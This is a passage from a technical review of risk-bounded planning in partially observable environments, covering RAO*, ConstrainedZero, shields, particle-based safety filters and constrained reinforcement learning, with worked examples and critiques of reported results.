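In the crossing with Δ = 0.05, going at once has a risk of 0.10, so the planner discards it immediately. LOOK has no immediate risk. A "blocked" reading has probability 0.18, so even if the agent took no risk after "clear", it could accept a risk of at most 0.05/0.18 ≈ 0.28 after "blocked". GO has a risk of 0.5 there, so the planner discards it too. The agent can go after "clear", where the risk is 0.012. The planner therefore returns the plan to look first, which has a reward of 7.82.

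This test never discards a plan that meets the bound, but it can keep one that doesn't. With Δ = 0.095, the limit after "blocked" rises to about 0.53, so GO passes there as well as after "clear". An agent that chose GO after both readings would fail with probability 0.10, which exceeds Δ. Zhitnikov and Indelman criticize RAO* because the planner still has to check the actions that remain. The test reduces the number of plans whose total risk the planner has to calculate, but it can't replace that calculation.

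How much work RAO* saves depends on the estimates. *Vulcan* (2018), which presents a rival algorithm for problems where the state is visible, notes that good estimates are hard to find when the environment isn't well known. In the worst case, RAO* has to recompute the best plan whenever it adds new states, and may go through every possible policy. Vulcan uses simulations instead, and in the worst case it explores every state but not every policy.

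*Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) applies a search of this kind to driving, where the hidden state includes other drivers' intentions. A car in the next lane will probably stay there, so the planner can usually pass it. If that car is closing in on a slower one ahead, it is much more likely to change lanes. A planner that assumes the same probability in both cases will be too cautious in the first or take too much risk in the second. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate each driver's manoeuvre from the car's recent positions, using typical trajectories learned from demonstrations. They report that changing Δ changes the driving style.

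Their bound applies to near collisions within the planning horizon, which starts at the current moment. The planner resets the bound in full for each new plan, so it doesn't limit the risk of a whole journey. The calculated risk also depends on the estimated intentions. If the other car has a 0.10 probability of changing lanes but the model estimates 0.02, a plan that is unsafe only when that car changes lanes has five times the calculated risk.

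### Stopping the search early

An optimistic risk estimate is useful for discarding plans, but it is dangerous if the search has to stop early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* gives an example with a failure bound of 2/3. When time runs out, RAO* has found a plan with an estimated risk of 1/4. The plan's true risk is 3/4, because RAO* hasn't yet explored a state where much of the danger lies and its estimate uses a risk of zero there.

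The paper's own algorithm, risk-aware POMCP, instead counts every unexplored future as a failure, so its estimate starts at 1 and falls as simulations find histories with an acceptable outcome. For the plan of looking first in the crossing, the estimate would drop to 0.19 once the search found the successful trips after "clear", and to 0.01 once it also found the detours after "blocked". If the search stopped between these two discoveries, the agent would overestimate the plan's risk by a factor of 19. It might give up reward unnecessarily, but it wouldn't accept a plan that breaks the bound. But if time runs out before any plan's estimate falls below the bound, the agent has to act without a guarantee.

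Unlike risk-aware POMCP, RAO* considers only deterministic policies, which is why it earns 7.82 in the crossing rather than the 8.34 of the best mixture. The loss can be arbitrarily large in other problems. If the only profitable action had a risk of 0.051, a deterministic agent with Δ = 0.05 could never take it, while a randomizing agent could take it 98% of the time. Risk-aware POMCP computes its action probabilities with a linear program over the histories it has found.

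Zhitnikov and Indelman's constraint requires every belief along the way to have a safety probability of at least δ, and lets at most a share ε of runs violate this requirement. A planner using this constraint can often accept or reject an action before examining all of its samples. Suppose it has a budget of 100 sampled observation sequences and ε is 0.1. It can reject an action once 11 sequences contain an unsafe belief, and accept it once 90 are safe. With δ = 0.95, the plan to look and then go regardless violates the requirement after every "blocked" reading, so the planner would reject it after about 61 samples on average. With ε = 0, it would reject the plan after the first "blocked" reading, which takes five or six samples on average.

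Every action that passes this test satisfies the constraint on the sampled sequences, so the planner doesn't need a second check. The belief also keeps its unsafe part, so the rewards and the constraint use the same observation probabilities. In Zhitnikov and Indelman's simulations, their planner was much faster than a chance-constrained baseline and had the same collision performance.

*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) extends the method to searches that may stop at any moment. In earlier online planners, dangerous actions stay in the search tree and distort the estimated values of the actions before them. The new method removes these actions and their contributions to the estimates during the search. Its safety check covers only the observations sampled so far, so it can miss rare dangers, as progressive widening can.

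### Short missions

For a mission with few steps, a planner can list every history and leave nothing to sampling. In *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, Khonji, Jasour and Williams write the problem as an integer linear program. It has one yes-or-no variable for each action after each possible history, and each of these actions has a fixed contribution to the reward and to the failure probability. For the crossing, the contributions are:

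| Action | Adds to expected reward | Adds to failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GO at the start | 9 | 0.10 |
| DETOUR at the start | 4 | 0 |
| LOOK at the start | −1 | 0 |
| GO after "clear" | 8.10 | 0.01 |
| DETOUR after "clear" | 3.28 | 0 |
| GO after "blocked" | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| DETOUR after "blocked" | 0.72 | 0 |

The program may choose at most one action after each history, and it may choose an action after a reading only if it also chooses LOOK. The risks of the chosen actions must add up to at most Δ. With Δ = 0.05, the best choice is LOOK, then GO after "clear" and DETOUR after "blocked", for a total of −1 + 8.10 + 0.72 = 7.82.

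For an ordinary POMDP with a small, fixed number of steps, a standard search finds the best plan in polynomial time. Khonji and colleagues prove that with a failure bound, finding the best deterministic plan is NP-hard, even if there are only two steps and the agent sees the state. This is because the branches of the plan share one allowance of risk, just as items in a knapsack problem share limited space.

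Suppose the first step leads to one of three situations, and in each the agent can take a risky action or do nothing. The risky actions add 7, 5 and 5 to the expected reward and 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05 to the failure probability, which must not exceed Δ = 0.10. The first action offers the most reward per unit of risk, but taking it leaves too little room for either of the others, so the expected reward is only 7. Taking the other two instead gives 10. With three situations the agent can try every combination, but each additional situation doubles the number of combinations. The problem is easier if the agent can randomize. It can then always take the first risky action and take the second 80% of the time, for an expected reward of 11.

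Khonji and colleagues give an approximation algorithm that finds a plan whose reward is at least 1 − ε times the best, for any ε the designer chooses. It rounds the rewards down to multiples of a small unit and records the lowest risk that achieves each possible total reward. With ε = 0.3, the unit in the example is 0.7, so the rewards become 10, 7 and 7 units. The lowest risk is 0.06 for a total of 10 units, 0.10 for 14 and 0.11 for 17, and the algorithm picks 14, the highest total within the failure bound. Because the algorithm rounds only the rewards, the plan may lose a little reward but never exceeds the failure bound.

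Its running time is proportional to n³/ε, where n is the number of actions across all histories. With three actions and two observations, n is 21 for two steps, 4,665 for five and about 36 million for ten. At ε = 0.1, five steps require on the order of a trillion operations, and ten steps require nearly half a trillion times as many. Khonji and colleagues argue that many real horizons are short and mention self-driving cars, which plan less than 10 seconds ahead. A 10-second horizon has five steps if the car makes a decision every two seconds and ten if it makes one every second. *Approximability and efficient algorithms for constrained fixed-horizon POMDPs with durative actions* (Khonji, 2023) later extends the fixed-horizon work to actions of different lengths, which could reduce the number of decisions.

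### Learning to predict failure

ConstrainedZero, by Moss and colleagues, replaces the hand-made estimates of reward and risk with a neural network. It builds on AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and used a network to guide its search. Brázdil and colleagues had already added a risk prediction to this approach for problems with a visible state. Their planner handled up to 6.5 million states, compared with 752 for an earlier method with formal guarantees, but it lacked those guarantees. ConstrainedZero applies the same idea to beliefs about a hidden state.

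The network takes a summary of the belief as input and has three output heads. The value head predicts the reward from that belief onward, the policy head gives a probability for each action, and the failure head predicts the probability that the mission will fail. To generate training data, the planner runs many simulated missions, using tree search with the current network. At each step it records the belief, the action probabilities from the search, the reward that followed and whether the mission failed at that step or later. The network then learns to predict the other three from the belief, and the next round of missions uses the improved network.

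The network has to be trained on examples of failure. With the bound of 0.00001 derived earlier for collision avoidance, 100,000 missions at the permitted rate would contain one failure on average, too few for the network to learn much. Moss and colleagues use looser bounds of 0.01 and 0.05.

The summary can also omit information needed to estimate risk. For LightDark, it consists of the mean and standard deviation of the agent's position. An agent that is equally likely to be at −3 or +3 therefore has the same summary as one whose belief is a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 3. If both stop, the first is certain to miss the goal region, while the second hits it 26% of the time. The search calculates the immediate risk of stopping from the full belief, so that calculation would reflect the difference, but the network's prediction of later risk would be the same for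 both agents.

During the search, the planner combines the immediate failure probability p with the predicted later one, p′:

p + δ(1 − p)p′

The factor δ is an optional discount on later failures. With δ = 1, the formula resembles RAO*'s recursion, but it assumes that present and later failures are independent. The search updates the whole belief instead of removing the runs that have already failed, so it can count one danger twice, which makes the planner too cautious. The formula can also underestimate the risk. Suppose one of two passages is blocked, the agent doesn't know which, and it plans to go through both. It is certain to fail, but the formula gives a failure probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

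Two of the three test problems don't depend on the assumption that failures are independent. In LightDark, the agent can fail only by stopping, which ends the run. In collision avoidance, a failure can occur only at the moment the aircraft pass each other. In both, at most one of p and p′ is above zero, so the formula is exact even if the failures aren't independent.

### A threshold that moves

The search stores an average failure probability F(b, a) for each action at each belief, just as it stores an average reward. The simplest way to enforce the bound is to choose only among actions with F(b, a) ≤ Δ. This rule is too strict in the crossing with Δ = 0.01. The plan to look first has a risk of exactly 0.01 from the start, but after a "clear" reading GO has a risk of 0.0122, so the rule would forbid GO and the agent would have taken a reading it can't use.

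ConstrainedZero gives each belief its own threshold Δ(b), which starts at Δ and changes after each update of a risk estimate:

- If F(b, a) > Δ(b), the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ).
- Otherwise, it falls by ηΔ.

The planner then moves the threshold, if necessary, into the range between the lowest and highest risk among the actions it has tried at that belief, so at least one action is always available. When it chooses an action, it uses the larger of Δ and Δ(b), so the threshold in use can exceed the designer's bound but never fall below it. If every action tried so far has an estimated risk of at least 0.3, the planner will accept a risk of 0.3.

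Moss and colleagues take the update from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that adjusts prediction intervals until they miss at a chosen rate. They cite a proof that the threshold converges to the desired target. But the update controls how often an estimate exceeds the threshold, not how often the agent fails. With Δ = 0.01, each rise in the threshold is 99 times as large as each fall, so the two balance when one estimate in a hundred is above the threshold. If all estimated risks at a belief lie between 0.2 and 0.4, the threshold would settle near 0.4. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the actual safety level may deviate from the target when the planner relies on approximations.

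### The test results

Moss and colleagues ran each version of the planner 100 times on each task. The table gives the share of runs that failed, followed by the average return.

| Version | LightDark, Δ = 0.01 | Collision avoidance, Δ = 0.01 | Carbon storage, Δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ConstrainedZero | 0.01, 13.07 | 0.00, −0.74 | 0.05, 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.66, 27.47 | 0.03, −1.00 | 0.69, 6.18 |
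| Search without the network | 0.01, 1.86 | 0.32, 0.00 | 1.00, 6.87 |
| Policy head only | 0.01, 12.88 | 0.00, −0.86 | 0.06, 2.45 |
| Value head only | 0.72, 28.00 | 0.16, −0.20 | 0.38, 4.27 |
| Failure head only | 0.80, 0.05 | 0.00, −1.62 | 0.00, 0.00 |

Only the full version met the bound on all three tasks. Its return on LightDark is less than half that of the fixed threshold, because acting safely takes longer there. The reward for stopping at the goal is 100 before discounting. In successful runs, the discounted reward averages about 13 for the full version and 81 for the fixed threshold, so the full version stops much later.

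In collision avoidance, the return penalizes alerts and reversals. The search without the network had a return of exactly zero, so it never issued an alert, and the aircraft came too close in 32 of 100 encounters. The full version had no such failures in 100 encounters, with an average penalty of 0.74.

A hundred runs are too few to confirm a bound of 0.01. At 95% confidence, one failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure probability of up to about 4.7%, and the five failures in carbon storage with up to about 10%. Even zero failures are compatible with up to 3%, although the standard error is then zero. Concluding that a failure probability is below 0.01 would take about 300 runs without a failure. The results show that ConstrainedZero fails far less often than some of the alternatives, but they don't establish that it keeps to its bounds. For carbon storage, the policy head alone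 exceeds the bound by one run in 100, which is well within chance.

The comparison with the fixed threshold is the most surprising. The moving threshold is never stricter than the fixed one, but the agent with the fixed threshold failed in 66 runs on LightDark and 69 on carbon storage, compared with 1 and 5 for the agent with the moving threshold. These differences are too large to be due to chance. Moss and colleagues say that a fixed constraint doesn't respond to the outcomes of the agent's actions.

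The search rule suggests a more specific cause. The planner multiplies an action's score by 1 if the action meets the threshold and by 0 if it doesn't. When no action meets a fixed threshold, all scores are zero, so the scores don't distinguish an action with a risk of 0.02 from one with a risk of 0.9. This may happen often early in training, when the failure predictions are still poor, and the network then learns from the resulting choices. The moving threshold prevents this by always admitting the least risky action tried. If this explanation is right, a fixed threshold would also work if the planner had a sensible rule for beliefs where no action qualifies, such as choosing the action with the lowest risk. The experiments don't include such a version.

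The benefit of searching during the run is less certain than the benefit of the adaptation. Moss and colleagues report that search improves on the policy head alone. The improvement is clear in collision avoidance, where the average penalty falls from 0.86 to 0.74, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.03. It is less clear on LightDark, where the returns are 13.07 and 12.88 with standard errors above 0.4, and on carbon storage, where the difference is about as large as its standard error. On these two tasks, most of the planner's performance seems to come from the trained policy.

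An agent that looked one step ahead and always chose the action with the lowest failure probability, as predicted by the failure head, failed in 80 of 100 runs on LightDark. It could have avoided failure completely by never stopping. The predictions must therefore have been wrong for the beliefs the agent reached, perhaps because the training missions rarely reached them. In carbon storage, the same kind of agent never caused a leak, but it also earned nothing.

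### The comparison with penalties

Moss and colleagues developed ConstrainedZero from BetaZero, an unconstrained planner that has no failure head and instead subtracts a penalty from the reward for each failure. They used the same network and search settings for both planners, and on LightDark they trained BetaZero with penalties from 10 to 1,000. The usual penalty in LightDark is 100, equal to the reward for reaching the goal.

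A small change in the penalty can greatly change how often the agent fails at this task. In the earlier illustration with a discount factor of 0.95, the agent could stop at once and miss the goal in 32% of runs, or visit the light first and miss it in 1%. Visiting the light becomes the better plan when the penalty exceeds about 104, so raising the penalty from the usual 100 to 110 would cut the failure rate from 32% to 1%.

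ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of failure probability and return than BetaZero did at any penalty tested, and its results varied less. Moss and colleagues note that BetaZero also performs well if the designer tries enough penalties. However, each new penalty changes the values the network has to learn, so the network must be retrained each time.

The better combination must come from how well each planner learns and searches, because exact planning would eliminate it, just as it would eliminate CPOMCPOW's lead over fixed weights. It is therefore not a general advantage of constraints over penalties. A separate failure head may be easier to train than a value head that must predict a mixture of ordinary rewards and rare, large penalties. The sweep covers only LightDark, so it can't show whether the lead would persist on other tasks.

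ConstrainedZero also needed some tuning. Moss and colleagues tried several values of the step size η on LightDark and chose 0.00001 because it was stable. Larger steps raised the threshold faster and produced riskier behaviour with higher returns, although Δ stayed at 0.01. A designer who sets a failure bound for this planner still has to choose η and then measure the failure rate to check that choice.

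## Blocking unsafe actions during execution

ConstrainedZero and the other planners with failure constraints rely on risk estimates, so a bad estimate can allow a dangerous action. A shield is a separate component that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks the action if safety could no longer be ensured afterward. The agent can choose among the remaining actions in any way, including at random.

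### Which states are possible

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) computes shields for tasks in which the agent must reach a goal with probability one and enter a failure state with probability zero. Since this requirement depends only on which states are possible, the shield needs only the support of the belief, which is the set of states with nonzero probability. After each action and observation, the new support contains every state that the action could have reached from the old support and that fits the observation. Computing this update requires the set of possible transitions, but not their probabilities.

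A POMDP has infinitely many beliefs but only finitely many supports. Junges and colleagues call a support winning if some policy achieves the task from it. The shield permits an action only if every support that could result from it is winning. The winning supports correspond to the viability kernel in problems with a visible state, because an agent can leave them well before it fails.

In the crossing example, the shield blocks GO both before and after a reading because the noisy sensor can never rule out a blocked passage. It permits LOOK because looking is safe and leaves DETOUR available. But an agent that looks must still detour, so it earns 3 instead of the 4 it would earn by detouring immediately.

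In practice, the designer decides which rare events to leave out of the model. Suppose the sensor has an error rate of 0.1% and the designer treats its readings as perfect. The shield would then permit GO after "clear", and the agent would fail in one run out of 10,000. That failure rate may be acceptable, but it is no longer zero, and the designer can't learn it from the shield's calculation. If the designer instead models sensor noise with a normal distribution, every reading is possible in every state, so no reading can rule out a danger.

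### Computing the winning supports

The number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states. One test problem used by Junges and colleagues has 65 states and about 3 × 10¹⁷ supports. Their algorithm avoids listing them by searching for simple policies and building on the ones it finds. It uses a solver for logical formulas to look for a policy that depends only on the latest observation, never reaches a failure state and always has a path to the goal. Every support from which this policy works is winning. The algorithm then adds a shortcut, meaning "follow the known policy from here", and searches again.

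The paper illustrates this with a small maze. Three branches lead down from a corridor, one at each end and one in the middle. The goal is at the bottom of the middle branch, and the other two end in traps. Halfway down, all three branches look the same. From either end of the corridor, an agent without memory can walk to the middle and go down. From halfway down an outer branch, it can't reach the goal, because it would have to go up there and later go down at the identical-looking spot in the middle branch. With the shortcut, it only has to go up once and then follow the policy already found.

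The algorithm can miss winning supports, but it never adds one that isn't winning. A missed support can make the shield stricter than necessary, but not less safe. Junges and colleagues ran their tests on a laptop with a limit of 15 minutes:

| Task on a grid | States | Supports | Policy from the start | Full search | Earlier method, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a grid with hidden traps | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | under 1 s | 30 s | 195 s |
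| Cross with limited fuel | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 s | 3 s | under 1 s |
| Collect a good rock, avoid bad ones | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 226 s | 753 s | no result |
| Evade a faster agent | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 576 s | 613 s | 270 s |
| Keep away from patrols | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 40 s | 745 s | 53 s |

The earlier method looks for a single policy, and the designer has to guess how much memory that policy needs. A standard model checker, which works on the supports directly, ran out of time or memory on all five problems.

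For a shield, the full search is worth the extra time. In the patrol task, the search that stopped once it found a policy that wins from the start found about 7 × 10¹⁰ winning supports, and the full search found about four million times as many. A shield based on the smaller set would block many harmless actions. Junges and colleagues also tested agents that chose randomly among the actions their shields allowed. These agents never failed and always reached the goal, but took many steps.

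### Shields for learners and planners

An agent that learns by trial and error often starts with random actions, and without a shield it has to fail before it can learn what to avoid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) restricts such agents to permitted actions from the start of training. This keeps them safe throughout training and often makes them learn faster. In one example, an agent can enter a region that leads to the goal, a harmless dead end, or a region with a small risk of failure. Without a shield, an agent that chooses at random enters the useful region in only a third of its runs and may take a long time to discover what is wrong with the other two, both of which the shield blocks.

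This works because the shield keeps the goal reachable as well as preventing failure. A shield that only prevents failure would let the agent into the dead end, and Carr and colleagues warn that such shields may even block every action. But the shield can't force the agent to make progress. The agent is certain to reach the goal eventually if it keeps trying every permitted action, but there is no limit on how long this takes.

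Carr and colleagues also tested agents that received the current support as an extra observation but had no shield. This helped them learn, but less than a shield did, and agents without a shield sometimes acted unsafely even after training. The support summarizes the past, whereas a shield also depends on where each action can lead. Agents that had trained behind a shield remained safe when the experimenters gradually removed it. This result is experimental and comes with no guarantee, and Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield where failure is unfortunate but not critical.

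Shields can also restrict a planner that searches during execution. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) adds shields to POMCP in four ways. The shields kept the agent safe with a negligible effect on planning time, and versions that split the shield into smaller parts could handle problems with millions of states.

Shielding only the agent's next action can lead to a worse choice than shielding the whole search tree. In the crossing, a planner that shields only the next action would evaluate LOOK as if GO were allowed after a "clear" reading. It would value LOOK at 7.82 and DETOUR at 4, so it would choose LOOK. The shield would then block GO, and the agent would end up with 3. If the shield applies throughout the tree, the planner values LOOK at 3 and chooses DETOUR at once.

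*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies a shield throughout the search tree in environments with other moving agents. At each planning step, the planner predicts the agents' paths, draws a region around each predicted position and computes new winning supports for the steps ahead. The search then prunes any action that leads to a set of particles outside the winning supports. Safety is again probabilistic, because another agent may leave its predicted region.

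A particle filter can also lose a rare state, and a shield that uses the particles as the support would then permit actions that are dangerous in that state. Tracking the exact support separately would prevent this.

*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) takes a looser approach that doesn't require winning supports. It blocks actions that depart from rules supplied by human experts. This improved POMCP's performance in two test domains, but the paper leaves verifying safety to future work.

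### Filters that permit some risk

When the designer accepts a small probability of failure, a shield based on supports is too strict. The safety filter of Vahs and colleagues works with particles instead and is one of three controllers for a robot that must reach a goal region and avoid an unsafe one:

- The goal controller steers towards the goal as if the mean of the particles were the robot's true position.
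- The information controller changes that command as little as possible while making progress towards a precise position estimate. It measures progress with a function that it has learned in simulation.
- The safety filter changes the resulting command as little as possible to keep enough of the particles safe.

The filter uses a safety margin h(x), which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A barrier condition limits how fast the margin may shrink as it approaches zero. Suppose there is a cliff at x = 10 and the robot moves without noise. A simple barrier condition would limit its speed towards the cliff to 10 − x. The limit is 2 for a particle at x = 8 and 0.5 for one at x = 9.5.

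If the filter had to protect every particle, a single one near the cliff could stop the robot. Vahs and colleagues decide how many it may ignore with conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranks. For each of the N particles, the filter records the smallest margin since the last measurement. It sorts the particles by this number and protects the best p of them, where

p = (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

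and δ is the permitted probability of failure between two measurements. With 999 particles and δ = 0.01, p is 990, so the filter may ignore the nine most endangered particles. If the true state is a random draw from the same distribution as the particles, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. With a probability of at least 0.99, its smallest margin is therefore at least as large as that of the 990th particle, which the filter has kept safe.

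The barrier condition for each protected particle is linear in the command, so finding the permitted command closest to the proposed one is a quadratic program, which is quick to solve even with thousands of conditions. On a real robot that floats on air bearings, the filter ran 50 times a second with 8,000 particles. To get through a narrow corridor, the robot first bumped into the top wall to find its vertical position. After the corridor, it bumped into a wall again to make sure it would reach the goal region.

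### What the guarantee requires

If the quadratic program always has a solution, the robot stays safe between consecutive measurements with probability at least 1 − δ. Vahs and colleagues extend this guarantee to a whole mission by also assuming that a measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. The probability of staying safe over M measurement intervals is then at least (1 − δ)^M.

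The assumption about measurements is a strong one. The probability that the robot is in an unsafe state equals the average of that probability after each possible reading. If the belief is exactly at its limit and the reading can change this probability, some readings must push the belief over the limit. The filter would then have to protect particles that are already unsafe. Vahs and colleagues report not observing this in their simulations or experiments. Keeping the belief some distance from the limit would make it less likely.

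The bound weakens quickly as measurements accumulate. With δ = 0.01 and five measurements a second, it guarantees safety over ten seconds with a probability of only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. To achieve a total failure probability of at most δ_total, the designer has to set

δ = 1 − (1 − δ_total)^(1/M)

The paper instead gives 1 − δ_total^(1/M), which is wrong. For δ_total = 5% and 100 measurements, this formula gives δ ≈ 0.03, and (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ is only about 0.05, so the guarantee would be 5% safety instead of 95%. The correct δ is about 0.0005. Conformal prediction then needs at least (1 − δ)/δ particles, or about 1,950, and at that minimum the filter can't exclude any of them.

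### The comparison with constrained planners

Vahs and colleagues compared their controllers with CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, the tree-search planners of Jamgochian and colleagues. In their version of LightDark, the goal is at the origin and the robot gets its most accurate readings right at the edge of an unsafe region. In Antenna, the robot moves in a plane and measures only its distance from an antenna, so it could be anywhere on a ring around the antenna. The table gives the percentages of 100 runs in which the robot reached the goal, stayed safe, and did both.

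| Controller | LightDark: goal, safe, both | Antenna: goal, safe, both |
|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW, time step 1 | 72, 69, 40 | not reported |
| CPOMCPOW, time step 0.1 | 52, 86, 47 | 0, 100, 0 |
| CPFT-DPW, time step 1 | 90, 35, 35 | not reported |
| CPFT-DPW, time step 0.1 | 66, 79, 56 | 0, 99, 0 |
| Goal controller alone | 51, 100, 51 | 53, 37, 33 |
| Goal controller and filter | 51, 100, 51 | 5, 98, 5 |
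| Goal and information controllers | 100, 3, 3 | 97, 41, 40 |
| All three | 99, 100, 99 | 95, 98, 95 |

On LightDark, shorter time steps made both planners safer but less likely to reach the goal. This supports the case for separate controllers.

The comparison doesn't show that filters are better than planners that bound the probability of failure, because the planners it tested, CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, limit expected cost instead. Vahs and colleagues based that cost on distance from the unsafe region, and they kept the planners' settings from the original paper even though the tasks were different. A planner that bounds failure probability, such as ConstrainedZero, would have been a closer match.

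The last four rows are more informative because they show what each controller contributes. On LightDark, the information controller without the filter drove the robot over the edge in 97 runs while searching for good readings. On Antenna, the filter without the information controller kept the robot safe in 98 runs, but the robot reached the goal in only five because its position estimate stayed too uncertain for it to proceed.

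In a third task, Bumper, the robot locates itself by touching walls, and its contact sensor is wrong 1% of the time. With δ = 0.01 the robot would not have moved from its initial belief, so Vahs and colleagues raised δ to 0.1. Over a ten-second run with 50 measurements, this guarantees safety with a probability of only about 0.005, but the robot stayed safe in up to 97 of 100 runs. When Vahs and colleagues allowed the information controller to gather information more slowly, the average path shortened from 7.1 to 4.2 metres, but safe runs fell from 97 to 88.

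### When no permitted action remains

Inside the winning supports, a shield always allows at least one action, because some policy can complete the task from there. If the agent starts outside them, as it may in a crossing without DETOUR, the shield has no safe action to allow. Winning supports can be rare. In a task where a robot must intercept another agent before it escapes, Junges and colleagues found about 92,000 among 64 billion supports.

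A safety filter can fail to find a safe command even if the robot has been safe so far. Suppose an oncoming vehicle is in one of two lanes and the robot doesn't know which. Half of the particles require it to steer left and the other half require it to steer right. If stopping wouldn't prevent a collision either, no command satisfies all the conditions, so the quadratic program has no solution and the guarantee no longer applies.

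The designer has to decide in advance what the agent should do in such cases. The agent can wait if standing still is safe. If waiting isn't an option, as with an aircraft, it can take the action with the lowest estimated failure probability. A shield based on supports doesn't use probabilities, so it can't identify that action, and the designer would need a second model for emergencies.

Another option is to turn the limit into a penalty. Enwerem and colleagues' robot-arm controller scores many candidate motions and penalizes those that exceed the risk limit. It then returns a weighted average of the candidates, so the arm always has a command to follow, even if every candidate exceeds the limit. Constraint tightening tries to prevent cases where no option meets the limits. The planner works with stricter limits than the real ones and keeps the difference in reserve. *PRISM* describes this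 as a common way to guarantee that a controller that replans at every step will still find a solution at the next step.

Sometimes a permitted action remains but makes no progress toward the goal. In one Bumper run, after the robot hit the right wall, its particles formed several separate clusters, some of them already in the goal region. The goal controller tried to move the robot northeast, but the filter blocked this because many particles would have crossed the unsafe region, and the robot stood still until time ran out. Vahs and colleagues added a rule that if the robot gains no information for more than a second, it moves in the direction expected to provide the most. This freed the robot in their example, but they don't claim that it always will.

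### When the model is wrong

Carr and colleagues prove that a shield remains valid even if the model's transition probabilities are wrong, as long as the model contains exactly the transitions that are possible in reality. If the passage in the crossing were blocked 30% of the time instead of 10%, a shielded agent would still never fail, whereas an agent that looks first would fail three times as often as planned.

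If the shield only has to prevent failure, the model can also include transitions that never happen. They can make the shield stricter but not less safe. (The paper's sentence introducing this theorem reverses the condition, but the formal definition is correct.) Extra transitions do more harm if the shield must also ensure that the agent reaches its goal. For example, if the model gives a jammed door a small chance of opening but in reality it never opens, the shield may let the agent keep trying the door forever.

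A shield can be unsafe if its model omits a possible transition. Suppose the sensor in the crossing is perfect, so the shield permits GO after "clear", but in 2% of those cases falling rocks block the passage before the agent gets through. If the model omits the rockfall, the agent fails in 1.8% of runs, with no warning from the support or the shield.

A safety filter also depends on the model's probabilities. Its guarantee requires the true state to be a random draw from the same distribution as the particles, which come from the model. Suppose a robot's wheels carry it 10% farther than the model predicts. After 50 metres without a useful measurement, it is 5 metres ahead of the centre of its particles. If the particles extend only 1 metre from that centre in each direction, the true position lies outside all of them. Using a million particles instead of a thousand wouldn't help, because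 they would still come from the wrong distribution.

Conformal prediction can account for errors in the model if the designer calibrates it on data from the real system. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) learn a model of the system's motion and measure its errors on separate recorded runs. They use these errors to compute an interval around each predicted state that contains the real state with a chosen probability. They then check whether every state in these intervals is safe for a given number of steps. They tested the method on seven control problems, including lane following and drone flight.

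However, their method assumes that the state is visible. To measure the prediction errors when it is hidden, the designer would need another record of the true state, such as one from motion-capture cameras in a laboratory. The resulting intervals would be valid only if the robot's later runs resembled the recorded ones.

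## Learning a constrained policy without a model

Planners and shields need a model of the world, or at least a simulator. Without one, the agent must learn from its own runs which actions bring reward and which lead to failure. Constrained reinforcement learning uses a Lagrange multiplier, as many planners do, but estimates reward and cost from experience.

For each action a after a history h, the learner keeps an estimate Q(h, a) of the reward to come and an estimate Q_C(h, a) of the cost to come. After each step, it moves the cost estimate towards what it has just experienced:

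Q_C(h, a) ← Q_C(h, a) + α [ c + γ Q_C(h′, a′) − Q_C(h, a) ]

Here c is the cost of the step, h′ and a′ are the next history and action, and α is a step size. The learner updates the reward estimate by the same rule, called temporal-difference learning. It then shifts its policy towards actions with a high Q − λQ_C. It raises λ when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers λ when the cost is below it.

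In the crossing, the cost estimate for GO after a "clear" reading would rise sharply towards 1 after each failure, fall slightly towards 0 after each success, and fluctuate around 0.0122. The learner needs a signal that reports each failure, but it doesn't need to know the sensor's error rate. Unlike a planner with a model, it can't account for unrecorded failures. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, point out that most methods for learning safely require true information about safety at some stage, if only to label the training data.

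### Failures during training

A learner that starts with λ = 0 ignores cost at first. In the earlier tree search example on the crossing, with Δ = 0.05 and a step size of 10, λ needed 27 updates to become large enough for the agent to look first. The failures during those updates were simulated. If a learner instead measures its cost over 100 real runs before each update, it chooses GO without looking first in about 2,700 runs and fails in about 270 of them, twice as many as the limit allows. Starting with a higher λ would reduce failures, but the learner would try GO less often and take longer to find out how risky it is.

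Shields avoid these failures if the designer knows which transitions are possible. Pflueger and Everett need only a simulator and the assumption that the agent can't recover from an unsafe state. Before the agent acts, their algorithm searches for a way back from the resulting state to the present one. If it finds one, the new state can't be unsafe. In a test with 15 obstacles and up to three million checks, the algorithm never approved an unsafe action. It wrongly rejected about 264,000 safe actions with a strict tolerance and about 28,000 with a looser one. The method assumes that the state is visible and that actions have predictable effects. It would also reject every safe action that the agent can't undo, such as going through a clear passage that it can't go back through.

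*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) starts from a cautious policy that the designer already trusts, perhaps from earlier data or a simulator. At each step, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. Suppose the limit is 5 and the cost so far is 3. The agent may take the action if the estimate is 1.5, but the cautious policy takes over if it is 2.5. The estimate is higher where the learned model is uncertain, so the algorithm allows more actions as the agent collects data.

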